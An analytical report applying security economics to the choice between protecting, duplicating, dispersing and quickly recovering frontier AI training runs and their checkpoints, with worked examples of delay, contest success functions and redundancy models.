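# Protection, redundancy and fast recovery as defences for long AI training runs

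## What is being defended, and what an attack costs

A frontier AI model is the product of a training run, a computation lasting weeks or months in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it predicts its training data well. Power cuts, broken cables, sabotage, cyberattacks and wartime missile strikes can all interrupt the run. A defender with a fixed budget can spend it on making attacks fail, with guards, access controls and hardened buildings, or on reducing the damage from successful attacks, with backups, capacity at several sites and quick repair. Economists have compared these two kinds of spending since at least 1972, and reliability engineers have modelled the same choice for power grids and other networks. Their models can be applied to AI training, but they need some adjustment because a developer can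 lose time as well as property.

### How a run works, and why one fault can stop it

A frontier model does not fit in the memory of any single chip, so engineers split it. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the usual arrangement, in which some chips hold different layers of the model, others share the arithmetic within a layer, and whole copies of the model work side by side on different slices of the data. In each training step, every copy processes its slice, calculates how the weights should change, exchanges that result with the other copies and applies the same update, so all the copies stay identical. The step cannot finish until every chip has done its part, so one slow or dead chip holds up the rest. *MoFa* (2025), a framework for predicting training speed, puts the typical cluster at tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most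 of this work), any one of which can halt the job.

With that many parts, failures are frequent. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters on 16,384 GPUs, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Most came from faulty processors or memory. Automated recovery still kept more than 90% of the time productive, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults. To cope with accidents, developers have already built much of what a defender against attacks would want.

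The central part of that machinery is the checkpoint, a saved state from which training can resume. It holds the weights, the optimizer state (running records of past adjustments, which the training algorithm uses to size the next ones) and the position in the training data, so that the resumed run neither skips nor repeats material. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the engineering behind reinforcement learning, adds that saved progress is useful only if the developer can load it onto whatever chips remain. This matters a good deal after an attack, because a developer with 12,000 chips left cannot use a checkpoint that loads only on 16,000.

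In *Leto*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2026) timed a recovery on 64 GPUs, with checkpoints in fast memory and standby machines already warmed up. It took 88 seconds: 35 to finish the setup and load the checkpoint, and 53 to redo the work done since the save. For a job on 131,072 GPUs, earlier work projects a failure every 14 minutes or so, and recoveries of 88 seconds each would take up 10.6% of the run. Kim and colleagues also separate failures that leave the hardware usable from fatal ones, after which the job needs repaired or spare machines. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. An attack that wrecks equipment causes only fatal failures, and a stock of spares sized for random faults, which disable a few machines at a time, will be too small to replace a building's worth of machines.

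Goodput, the share of allocated cluster time spent on useful training steps, sums up these losses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead divides useful training time by the whole duration of the run. It reports 77.0% for a 21.9-day pretraining run, and 92.3% for the final fifth of the steps, after engineers had fixed a number of problems. The cluster was doing other work for 1.7 of the roughly five lost days, and excluding that time raises the 77.0% to about 83%. A run can therefore lose several days in three weeks without being attacked, and a defender should judge the harm of an attack against that baseline.

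### Lowering the chance of a loss, or its size

In this report, *protection* means spending that lowers the chance of a successful attack, for example on access control, guards, hardened buildings or air defence. *Redundancy* means having more copies or capacity than the task needs, so that the developer can lose some and still complete it. *Dispersal* means placing the copies or capacity at sites far enough apart that one event is unlikely to reach them all. *Recovery* means restoring work after a successful attack, and spending on it shortens the interruption.

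Redundancy and dispersal are easy to confuse. Three copies of a checkpoint in one building are redundant but not dispersed, so one fire can destroy them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness disables several copies or sites at once. Distance removes only some common causes. Two storage sites a thousand kilometres apart still share a weakness if the same administrator account can erase both.

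These terms rest on a distinction that the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew in 1972 between *self-protection*, which is spending that lowers the probability of a loss, and *self-insurance*, which is spending that lowers its size. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, a study of how firms divide security spending, illustrates the two with a burglar alarm, which keeps intruders out, and a sprinkler system, which limits what a fire destroys. Protection here means self-protection, while redundancy, dispersal and recovery are forms of self-insurance. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, extended the distinction from households and firms to countries pursuing their own security.

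In most economic models of self-insurance, the owner pays to reduce losses in advance, as when installing sprinklers before a fire. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* moves part of the decision to after the event, because the victim of a cyberattack learns how bad the damage is and only then decides how much to spend on containing it. Training runs need both kinds of spending. A developer can wait until after an attack to rent chips or fly in technicians, but has to save checkpoints beforehand.

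Commercial insurance fits this problem less well than it fits burglary. The same study finds that cyber insurance mostly weakens a firm's efforts to prevent a breach while increasing its efforts after one, so its effect on security is mixed. And if the developer's main loss is two months of delay, an insurance payout that covers the chips won't recover that time.

A fire has no budget and does not adapt, whereas an attacker has one and does. To bring the attacker's spending into the calculation, economists use a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' spending into the probability that the attack succeeds. The simplest version, usually traced to Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying in 1980, is a ratio:

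p = attack / (attack + protection)

Suppose an attacker spends $10 million on an operation against a site that the defender has spent $30 million protecting. The attack succeeds with probability 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%. Another $10 million of protection lowers that to 20%, and $10 million more lowers it to about 17%, so each addition lowers it by less than the one before. The probability never reaches zero while the attacker spends anything. If both sides double their spending, the probability stays the same, which is a problem for a defender facing a rich opponent.

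The ratio is a convenient assumption, not a measurement. It gives a dollar spent on attack the same weight as a dollar spent on protection, though at a badly designed site the attacker's dollar may achieve much more. A common refinement raises both amounts to a power m, which sets how much an advantage in spending matters. With m = 2 the attack in the example succeeds 10% of the time, and with m = 0.5 about 37%. For a data centre, m is a guess, and the attacker's budget usually is too. The formula is still useful for comparing plans under the same guesses, especially if the ranking of the plans stays the same when the guesses change.

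### The delay formula

Protection works on p. Everything else in the defender's budget works on the harm that follows a successful attack, and for a training run the natural unit of harm is the day:

delay = work since the last usable checkpoint + restart time + extra time because capacity is missing

The first term is training that the developer has to repeat. Restart time is the time from when training steps stop to when they resume, including waiting for power, inspecting machines and loading the checkpoint. The last term covers the slower progress afterwards, when the run has fewer chips than before.

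Suppose an attack destroys a quarter of the chips on day 60 of a planned 90-day run. The last usable checkpoint is six hours old, and the developer needs two days to restart the run on the remaining chips. From that checkpoint, the rest of the work would take 30 days and 6 hours at full speed. At three quarters of the speed, it takes 40 days and 8 hours. This assumes that speed falls in proportion to the number of chips, which is roughly the best case. The total delay is 12 days and 8 hours: 6 hours of lost work, 2 days to restart, and 10 days and 2 hours from slower training.

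Almost all of the delay comes from the missing chips. A checkpoint one hour old instead of six would save only 6 hours and 40 minutes, the time needed to redo five hours of work at three quarters of the speed. Replacement chips that arrived 12 days after the restart would cut the delay by a week, to five days and six hours, because the run would lose only a quarter of those 12 days. If the destroyed building also held every checkpoint, lost work would account for most of the delay, which is why the formula includes the word *usable*. The first term would then be 60 days, all 90 days of work would have to run at three quarters of the speed, and the delay would come to 92 days.

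The two halves of the budget can be compared by multiplying the delay from a successful attack by the probability of success. If an attempted attack has a 25% chance of causing a delay of 12 days and 8 hours, the average delay per attempt is 3.1 days. The extra $10 million of protection lowers that to 2.5 days, and a firm arrangement for replacement chips lowers it to 1.3. Which is the better purchase depends on what the arrangement costs. A developer that could absorb a week's delay but would be ruined by a three-month delay also has reason to pay more to avoid the longer one than the average suggests.

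### Four kinds of attack

A **brief interruption** cuts power, cooling or the network but leaves the machines intact. The developer loses the work done since the last save and the time it takes to restart, then resumes at full capacity. Existing systems handle accidental interruptions well. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance's recovery system, ByteRobust, kept training productive 97% of the time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Unlike an accident, an attacker can strike repeatedly or choose to strike just before a save, which affects how often the developer should save.

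When an attack **destroys a site**, the missing capacity is the largest term, as in the example. The first term stays small only if a recent checkpoint survives elsewhere.

**Silent corruption** is damage to the model, its data or its backups that does not stop the run and that the developer notices late or never. It affects the first term because the last usable checkpoint is the last one saved before the damage began, and every later one contains the fault. Kim and colleagues explain that recovery has to be exact because small disturbances can steer training to a different result without any visible sign and are hard to diagnose.

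Faults without a clear signal are fairly common even when nobody causes them deliberately. Over the same three months, ByteRobust recorded 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones (about 13% of the total), in which performance degraded without an explicit fault signal. That is a failure every three minutes, too many for a single run that stayed 97% productive, so the count presumably covers many jobs. Most of the implicit failures would have slowed a job rather than poisoned a model, so the 13% figure shows that monitoring misses some faults but is weak evidence of how often it would miss deliberate corruption. The formula also leaves out corruption that the developer never notices, which causes no delay but does harm through whatever the corrupted model goes on to do.

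**Theft of weights** leaves all three terms at zero. The thief takes a copy, the original stays in place, and the run finishes on schedule. Recovery cannot undo the theft, because restoring a backup does nothing to the thief's copy. Only protection lowers this risk, and each additional backup is one more place to steal from. The developer's loss comes from what a rival gains. A developer six months ahead could lose most of that lead in an afternoon.

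The table applies the formula to the same 90-day run, attacked or found damaged on day 60. The inputs are invented.

| Attack | Work to redo | Restart | Missing capacity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief interruption | 6 hours | 6 hours | none | 12 hours |
| Destruction of a quarter of the chips | 6 hours | 2 days | 10 days 2 hours | 12 days 8 hours |
| Silent corruption that began on day 40 | 20 days | 3 days | none | 23 days |
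| Theft of weights | none | none | none | none, but a rival has the model |

In this case the corruption breaks no equipment but delays the run longer than the destruction does, because nobody notices it for 20 days. If the developer found the damage within a day, the delay would be four days.

### What a day is worth

Developers behave as if time matters more to them than chips. The research institute Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have used more computation to train GPT-5 but probably chose not to, because training would have taken longer and the company was under market pressure. This is an outsider's inference, but a reasonable one. Developers' leads over competitors are also short. Epoch AI estimates that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, and direct competitors are presumably closer than that. The 23 days in the table are about 6% of a twelve-month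 lead and a quarter of a three-month lead.

A rough comparison in dollars supports the same conclusion. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Only part of such a sum goes on the runs that produce released models. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion bill for the first half of 2026 went on research and development (R&D), and less than a third on serving customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of R&D compute for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for the smaller Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were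 never released.

Suppose two thirds of the third-quarter figure was R&D and a tenth of that went on final runs. Those runs would have cost about $7 million a day. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue that quarter at $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day. A delayed model would therefore cost more in lost sales than in idle chips if the delay reduced revenue by more than about 4%. The one-tenth share comes from another company in another year, so the threshold could easily be 2% or 10%. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth that quarter to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals', but notes that others attributed it to seasonal effects.

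However, delaying a run doesn't necessarily delay the developer by as much, because the other nine tenths of R&D compute may be untouched and the researchers keep working. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that if a deliberate slowdown of AI development pauses only the training runs, improvements in method accumulate unused, and progress can jump when the runs resume. A developer whose run slips by three weeks may therefore finish with a slightly better model and lose less than three weeks of progress. This effect weakens as models take over the research, because a late model delays the experiments it would have carried out. Anthropic is betting on such automation, and Mowshowitz reads its filing as a claim that the business will lose to its rivals without it. Experiments also often use the same kind of chips as the run,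 so a developer willing to pause them can replace lost capacity with chips that an attack on the run's own site has not touched.

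## Dividing money between prevention and recovery at one site

The earlier comparison between another $10 million of protection and an arrangement for replacement chips involved two fixed purchases. A defender who can spend any amount on either needs a rule for dividing the money. *Preventive-Reactive Defense Tradeoffs in Resource Allocation Contests* (Paarporn and Xu, 2024) gives such a rule for computer networks. The mathematics for a network with one computer also applies to any single site that an attacker may disable and the defender must then restore.

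### Two budgets and two phases

The defender has a budget X and the attacker a budget Y, in the same units. The defender divides X into x1 for protection and x2 for recovery. In the first phase the attack succeeds with probability

p = Y / (Y + x1)

which is the simplest contest success function. If it succeeds, the site stays down in the second phase for a random time whose average is

T = 1 + e / (d + x2)

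Here d is the recovery capacity the site already has, and e sets how much recovery depends on money. T never falls below 1 however much the defender spends, so the unit of time is the fastest average recovery that money could buy. The defender wants to minimise p × T, the average downtime per attack, and the attacker wants to maximise it.

Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. Paarporn and Xu assume that the defender cannot tell which computers the attacker has breached, so it must also commit the recovery money in advance. With one site, the attacker spends all of Y on it. With several, both sides spread their money in proportion to the loss a breach of each would cause, so faster recovery at one also reduces what the attacker spends there.

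### The best split

Moving a little money from protection to recovery raises p and shortens T. Because the cost is the product of the two, the best split is the point where the percentage rise in p equals the percentage fall in T. Per unit of money moved, p rises by the fraction 1 / (Y + X − x2), and T falls by the fraction e / ((d + x2)(d + x2 + e)). Setting these equal gives a quadratic equation in d + x2, and its positive root gives

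x2* = √(e² + e(d + X + Y)) − (e + d)

If the result is below zero, protection gets the whole budget. If it is above X, recovery does.

When e = 0.5, d = 0.1 and X = 1, the site takes 6 units of time to recover if no new money goes to recovery, and 1.45 units if the whole budget does.

| Attacker's budget Y | Best share for recovery | Chance of a breach at the best split | Cost at the best split | Cost, even split | Cost, all recovery | Cost, all protection |
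|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% | 13% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 54% | 69% | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.45 | 3.00 |
| 3.52 | 100% | 100% | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.45 | 4.67 |

Suppose the defender has $40 million and one unit of time is two days. In the middle row, the attacker also has $40 million, and the site takes 12 days to restore unless the defender spends more on recovery. The average loss per attack is 2.4 days at the best split, 2.9 days if the whole budget goes to recovery, and 6 days if it all goes to protection.

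An even split comes within about 10% of the best result in all three rows. Defenders usually have to guess the attacker's budget, so this is probably more useful to them than the exact percentages. However, giving recovery too little can raise the cost more than giving it too much. At Y = 1, giving recovery only a quarter of the budget raises the cost from 1.22 to 1.39, while giving it three quarters raises the cost to 1.27.

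### Why a stronger attacker shifts money to recovery

Suppose the defender has spent 0.5 on protection and adds 0.1. Against an attacker with 0.1 to spend, the chance of a breach falls from 16.7% to 14.3%, or by one seventh. Against an attacker with 3.52, it falls from 87.6% to 85.4%, or by about one fortieth. Raising recovery spending from 0.4 to 0.5 instead shortens the outage by one twelfth, whoever the attacker is. The extra 0.1 is therefore better spent on protection against the weak attacker and on recovery against the strong one.

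Recovery still gets a share of the money when the attacker is very weak. In the one-site example, the share falls only to 29% as Y approaches zero, and in Paarporn and Xu's three-computer example, it is about 25% when Y is near zero. When Y is tiny, the chance of a breach is roughly Y / x1, so halving Y halves the expected loss under every plan and doesn't change the plans' ranking.

Existing recovery capacity, d, can push the recovery share to zero. The formula gives everything to protection when X + Y is no more than d + d²/e. If the defender and attacker each have a budget of 1, the defender should spend 54% on recovery when d = 0.1 but nothing more on it when d = 0.8. A single percentage for the whole security budget would hide how much d varies between kinds of attack. Frontier developers already restart quickly after a brief power or network failure, so new money against that kind of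 attack should go mostly to protection. Few of them can quickly replace a building full of chips, so d is close to zero for that loss.

The bottom row of the table needs care too, because the formula includes only one attacker. With no spending on protection, every attack succeeds, even one by a vandal with a crowbar. If nine in ten attempts come from the weak attacker (Y = 0.1) and one in ten from the strong attacker (Y = 3.52), and the defender must choose a single split for both, the best share for recovery is about 41%, at an average cost of 0.43. Putting everything into recovery would still cost 1.45.

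### Changing the cost of downtime

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of research methods, writes the choice in a more general form. A defender who starts with wealth W and spends x on defence and y on recovery has R = W − x − y left, and chooses x and y to maximise

p · U(R − L) + (1 − p) · U(R)

where p is the chance of a breach, which depends on x, L is the loss that remains after recovery, which depends on y, and U expresses how much the defender minds large losses. The review warns that the answer follows from assumed functions and not from measurements, and asks modellers to say where each function comes from and to vary it. Doing that to the one-site model moves the answer a long way.

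In the basic model, ten days of downtime are ten times as bad as one, which understates the harm of a long outage to a developer with a short lead. If the harm grows with the square of the downtime, the best share of the money to spend on recovery rises from 54% to 78% at Y = 1, and from 32% to 48% at Y = 0.1. The share rises because shortening the outage by 1% then reduces the harm by about 2%, while lowering the chance of a breach by 1% still reduces it by only 1%.

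The curve for recovery is a guess too. Dong, Zhen and colleagues (2024), in *Building cybersecurity resilience*, find that a nonlinear recovery function calls for less spending on defence, and less in total, than a linear one. The one-site model uses a smooth curve, in which each extra dollar speeds up recovery a little less than the one before. Real recovery often depends on purchases that can't be divided, such as a spare transformer, so a defender may have to choose between paying the full price and buying nothing.

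### When some of the harm is permanent

Recovery cannot undo some losses, most clearly the theft of the weights. If every successful attack also causes a fixed loss of 5 time units (10 days in the dollar example), the best share for recovery at Y = 1 drops from 54% to 24%. The attacker's budget at which all the money should go to recovery rises from 3.52 to about 15.6.

In this version, a stronger attacker still shifts money towards recovery, but more slowly. The opposite happens in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which divides a fixed budget between detection, to limit reversible harm, and prevention, to limit irreversible catastrophes. In that model, detection also deflects attackers towards targets where the harm is irreversible. Above a threshold of attacker capability, the whole budget goes to prevention.

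The fixed-loss calculation shows that permanent loss alone does not explain the reversal. The two models also make different assumptions about protection. In the contest formula, a given amount of protection achieves less against a stronger attacker, while in the financial model each unit of prevention cuts the hazard of catastrophe by the same percentage against any attacker. A developer therefore has to ask whether an attacker can defeat a particular safeguard by outspending the defender. Guards and fences can be defeated this way, but keeping a copy of the weights off every networked machine may hold up much better, because a larger budget doesn't help an attacker who has no connection to use.

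### When one failure affects several systems

Paarporn and Xu treat each computer's breach as independent and add up the downtimes. Neither assumption holds at a training site. The run needs power, cooling and the network all working, so if each has an independent 20% chance of failing, the run has a 49% chance of stopping. If two of them fail at once, the run is down for the longer of the two repair times, but the model would add both.

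In *A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks*, Helfrich and Grass (2026) model hospital services that depend on IT systems. Several hospitals share some of these systems, so one attack can reduce capacity in many places. The defender first buys IT controls, backup capacity and cooperation agreements between hospitals. The attacker sees these purchases and chooses the most damaging attack. The defender then sees the damage and reschedules treatment using the reserves it bought.

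When the model was applied to data from German hospitals, the best plans strengthened IT everywhere and concentrated backup capacity and cooperation in cities. The even protection pushed the attacker towards the cities, where patients can move quickly to another hospital. Similarly, it may be best for a training site to give the most protection to the parts that take longest to replace, and to rely on recovery for parts with spares nearby. The model assumes that an attacker with full knowledge chooses the most damaging attack, so its plans will look cautious to a defender who mostly faces opportunists.

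### When the defender can see some of the breaches

The assumption that the defender cannot see breaches suits a hidden intruder but not a building on fire. In *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals*, Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn (2025) give each computer an imperfect sensor and let the defender wait for the sensor readings before allocating the recovery money. Suppose a computer has a 10% chance of being breached, and its sensor detects 90% of breaches but also goes off 10% of the time when there is no breach. The chance of a breach is then 50% after an alarm and about 1% if there is no alarm.

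Better detection raises the share of the budget that goes to protection, and more false alarms lower it. The proof uses the direction of each effect without solving for the best split, so the argument relies heavily on the numerical runs, which use a budget of 10. Sensors let the defender send recovery money to the right machine, so less is needed for the same recovery and the defender can move the rest to protection. Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues credit the savings mainly to the extra protection, but that depends on the sensors saving recovery money first. If there is only one machine, all the recovery money goes there anyway, so the sensor is worth nothing in this model.

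In the paper's two-computer simulation with perfect sensors, sensing helps most when the chance of a breach is around 10%. The paper's theorem puts the peak at a chance of almost zero. That cannot be right for two computers, because if one computer is certainly safe, the defender has no choice to make and the sensor adds nothing.

The extension makes simplifications that matter for a training run. It assumes that sensors are free and that the attacker does not react to them. It also leaves out the benefit of detecting a breach sooner, although Paarporn and Xu count the time until detection as part of the recovery time. In the earlier example of silent corruption, prompt detection saved 19 days. For a single site, monitoring therefore belongs in the recovery budget and may be one of the best uses of that money.

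### An attacker who can give up

So far the attacker's budget has been fixed. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, let the attacker look at the defences and then decide how hard to try, or whether to try at all. Their subject is weaknesses in AI software. The defender finds and fixes weaknesses at a rate m before anyone exploits them, and repairs successful attacks at a rate μ. The attacker earns more the longer a breach lasts and pays for the effort of searching. A threshold θ combines the attacker's gain per unit of time, search skill and search cost. If m × μ reaches θ, the attacker's best choice is to do nothing. Below it, the attack succeeds with probability

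p = 1 − √(mμ/θ)

With θ = 4 and both rates at 1, half of the attacks succeed and a breach lasts one unit of time on average, so the expected loss is 0.5. Doubling the rate of discovery lowers the chance of success to 29% and the loss to 0.29. Doubling the repair rate lowers the chance of success by the same amount and also halves the average length of a breach, so the loss falls to 0.15. Doubling both makes the attacker give up. Fast recovery therefore also prevents some breaches, an effect that a model with a fixed attack budget leaves out.

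If extra discovery is expensive relative to the loss it prevents, the defender does better to accept some attacks than to pay for full deterrence. A rise in attempts does not mean that the defence is failing. In this model, as discovery improves, the attacker tries harder to compensate until the chance of success has fallen to 50%, and then reduces effort.

This kind of deterrence works on attackers who gain more the longer an outage lasts, such as a rival who wants to delay a training run. It does not deter a thief who wants to copy the weights, because a slow repair adds nothing to what the thief gains.

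### Backups as a bargaining tool

Backups can influence the attacker in another way when the attack uses ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, modelled the decision to invest in backups and asked how far backups across a whole industry could deter attacks. Yin, Sarabi and Liu, in *Deterrence, Backup, or Insurance*, also model spending on general protection and the possibility that restoring from backup fails.

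The defender in their game first chooses how much to spend on prevention and on recovery. If the attack succeeds, the attacker names a ransom. The defender can pay at once or try to restore the data, which loses business and may end in paying anyway. The outcome depends mainly on how much the attempt costs. For example, in a simplified version that ignores the defender's dislike of risk, suppose the data is worth 100 and restoration fails 20% of the time.

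- If an attempt costs 90, the defender would rather pay 100 than spend 90 and still face a 20% chance of paying. The attacker demands the full 100, and backups are useless.
- If an attempt costs 30, the defender will pay up to 37.5 to avoid it. The attacker prefers a certain 37.5 to a 20% chance of 100, asks for 37.5 and gets it. The backups have saved 62.5 without anyone using them.
- If an attempt costs 5, the defender would pay only 6.25 to avoid it. The attacker does better demanding 100 and hoping that restoration fails.

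In the full model, too, the defender spends most on backups in the middle case, where they serve only as a threat, and abandons them when restoring is too expensive. Among the real cases Yin and colleagues mention, Colonial Pipeline paid a $4.4 million ransom almost immediately, Fujifilm restored its network from backups, and Atlanta refused a demand for about $52,000 and eventually spent $2.6 million on rebuilding.

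An attack harms a developer mostly through delay, so a complete set of checkpoints gives little bargaining power if restoring it takes a month. The game also assumes that the attacker wants money. Backups can lower the ransom such an attacker can demand, but against a saboteur who wants to stop the run, they help only by restoring what was lost.

When Yin and colleagues add an insurer to their second game, the defender cuts protection somewhat and backups almost entirely. The attacker in this game does not react to the defender's choices, so backups already have no deterrent value, which exaggerates the effect of insurance. Dong and colleagues find that insurance lowers spending on defence, while *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* reports that it increases effort after a breach. The kind of defence that insurance reduces seems to depend on which losses the policy covers and when the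 defender has to spend.

### When several parties share the protection

Yin's defender makes every decision alone, but at a training site the developer, the cloud provider and the power company may each be responsible for part of the protection. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) studies such groups. Each of N players can buy protection, which contributes to the group's shared level of security, and backup, which reduces only that player's own loss. Attacks arrive with a fixed probability, so backups don't influence the attacker in this model.

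Suppose a group has four players and its security is the average of their efforts. Each player expects to lose 30 without any defence, full protection costs 10 and full backup costs 15. If all four protect, each pays 10 and loses nothing. But one player's protection reduces that player's own loss by only 7.5, so none of them buys it and each pays 15 for backup. A central planner would have everyone protect whenever protection costs less than both the expected loss and backup, as it does here. Players deciding for themselves will protect only if the expected loss exceeds the cost of protection multiplied by the number of players, so cooperation becomes harder as the group grows.

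In the weakest-link game, the least protected player sets the security of the whole group. This is the closest of the five games to a training run, which stops if any essential part fails. With the same prices, players keep protecting only if the lowest level of protection in the group is above 75%. Below that, everyone does better with backup. Even when all players intend to cooperate, if each of 100 players has a 1% chance of neglecting protection, all 100 protect only 37% of the time.

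In one of the remaining games, the best-protected player secures everyone, so a planner would have one player protect fully and the rest do nothing. In another, the attacker picks the least protected player, so everyone overspends trying not to be that player. A planner might instead set up a decoy to attract the attack.

The defender in the ransomware game neglects backup first, because restoring is too expensive or an insurer pays, while players in *Secure or Insure?* neglect protection first, because each gets only part of its benefit. A developer can act as the planner for its own teams by paying for shared protection centrally. It can't do that for a power company, so it has to use contracts or plan for the supplier to fail. Grossklags and colleagues also caution managers against treating replicated and failover systems as independent resources.

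Grossklags, Christin and Chuang also had Berkeley students play the weakest-link game in a small pilot experiment, reported in *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*. Two games had two players each and one had three. Each game had 150 five-second rounds, with an attack in about a third of them. Players used two sliders to set their protection and backup, which cost the same. They knew whether an attack had occurred in the last round, but not how many others were playing, what the others did or how the game worked. In theory, each group would settle on either protection without backup or backup without protection.

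None of them did. One pair reached high protection and then kept paying for a lot of backup, although few attacks succeeded after round 50. In the three-player game, one student soon settled on low protection and high backup, and another ended up close to the same split. The third kept buying protection, even though the other two students' choices had made it nearly worthless.

An experiment in which seven students played for twelve and a half minutes can't show how a security director behaves. But a director usually gets worse feedback than the students did, because serious attacks are rare and it is hard to tell whether protection deterred an attack or none was coming. Grossklags and colleagues noticed that some players were reluctant to move the two sliders separately, which made it hard for them to learn what each one did. A developer that raises both budgets together after an incident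 will also find it hard to separate their effects.

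## Choosing between more copies and better protection for each

A defender with several sites, or several copies of one file, must choose between adding more and protecting each one better, because every copy costs money that could have protected the others. Five checkpoints behind ordinary locks may be safer or less safe than one in a vault. Gregory Levitin, of the Israel Electric Corporation, and Kjell Hausken, of the University of Stavanger, studied this choice in a series of papers from 2008 onwards. The better option depends mostly on how much has to survive.

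### The basic model

*Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) describes a defender who divides money between buying identical elements, such as generators, servers or copies of a file, and protecting them. The attacker spreads its effort evenly over all the elements or a subset it chooses, and a contest success function gives the probability that each one is destroyed. *Trade-Off Between Redundancy, Protection, and Imperfect False Targets in Defending Parallel Systems* (Xiao and Peng, 2018) gives the equations for a version in which the attacker moves second and knows what the defender has bought.

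Call the defender's budget r, the attacker's budget R, the number of elements N and the price of each y. Each element then gets (r − Ny)/N of protection and, if the attacker goes after all of them, R/N of attack. The two Ns cancel, so each element falls with probability

v = R^m / (R^m + (r − Ny)^m)

where the power m is the steepness of the contest. Buying another element forces the attacker to spread its effort more thinly but does the same to the defender's protection, and the defender also has to pay for the element.

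In the simplest case, both budgets are 10, each element costs 1 and m = 1. The formula then gives each element a probability v = 10/(20 − N) of falling. If the elements fall independently, all N fall with probability v^N.

| Elements | Protection for each | Chance that each falls, and average share lost | Chance that all fall | Chance that at least one falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
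| 2 | 4 | 56% | 31% | 80% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 59% | 20% | 93% |
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 13% | 99.6% |
| 7 | 0.4 | 77% | 16% | over 99.9% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 91% | 42% | over 99.9% |

### When one survivor is enough

A developer that has lost its cluster needs only one good checkpoint to resume from, so the relevant column is the chance of losing every copy. Going from one copy to five cuts that chance from 53% to 13%, even though each copy is easier to destroy. A sixth copy makes almost no difference, and with more than six the chance rises. A defender who bought ten copies would have nothing left to protect them with and would lose them all.

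The best number of copies hardly depends on the attacker's budget. It falls only from six to five when the budget rises from 5 to 20, although the chance of losing everything rises from 3% to 33%. The price of a copy matters much more. At half the price, the defender can buy eleven copies for slightly more than the five cost before, and the chance of total loss drops to 1.7%. A checkpoint costs little compared with the cluster that produced it, so a developer can usually afford many copies.

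For theft of the weights, the column to read is the last one, which rises from 53% with one copy to 99.6% with five.

### When output has to meet demand

Now suppose the elements are sites, each costing 1, and the developer divides a fixed number of chips among them. The average share of chips lost equals each site's chance of falling. Going from one site to five therefore raises the average loss from 53% to 67%, but cuts the chance of losing all the chips by three quarters.

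Hausken and Levitin (2008), in *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity*, prove a general version of this. If a system has total output G and any loss of output counts as damage, each of N equal elements contributes G/N and is destroyed with probability v, so the average damage is N × v × G/N = vG, which doesn't depend on N. Splitting the system therefore doesn't reduce average damage even when it costs nothing, as long as the contest intensity m stays the same, and any cost of splitting increases the damage. This makes redundancy much better suited to information than to compute.

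However, the average share lost is only a rough guide to delay. Suppose a run has 30 days of work left, replacement chips take 60 days to arrive, and the surviving sites can carry on training without the others. Excluding repeated work and restart time, the average delay is 32 days with one site, 33 with two and 39 with five, so one site is slightly better. Dispersing compute shortens the average delay when the chips are very hard to replace. If replacements take a year, the average delay is 192 days with one site and 106 with five, because a developer that loses its only site has to wait the whole year.

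A developer can also buy more capacity than it needs. In the example, each element supplies one unit of output and demand is four units. With exactly four elements, 63% of demand goes unmet on average. This falls to 57% with six elements and rises again as more are added, a small gain compared with that from extra copies of a checkpoint. The chance of any shortfall is 98% with four elements and still 94% with six. Hausken and Levitin treat the average shortfall and the chance of any shortfall as two kinds of damage. The average suits a training run that can continue at lower speed, while the chance of any shortfall suits a system that fails completely below its required output.

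In *Meeting a demand vs. enhancing protections in homogeneous parallel systems*, Levitin and Hausken (2009) also distinguish *forced losses*, which an attack causes, from *planned losses*, which arise because the defender bought too few elements to meet demand. A developer that spends money on guards instead of chips trains more slowly whether or not anyone attacks, so comparing the two only by how they perform in an attack undervalues the chips.

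Splitting a run across sites is worst when the run needs all of them. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes this as a weakest-link objective for the defender, who has to hold every site, and a best-shot objective for the attacker, who needs only one. In the example, the chance of an interruption is 53% with one site and 99.6% with five. In Hausken's *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (2007), the attacker and defender swap roles between a system that needs every component and one that needs any single component.

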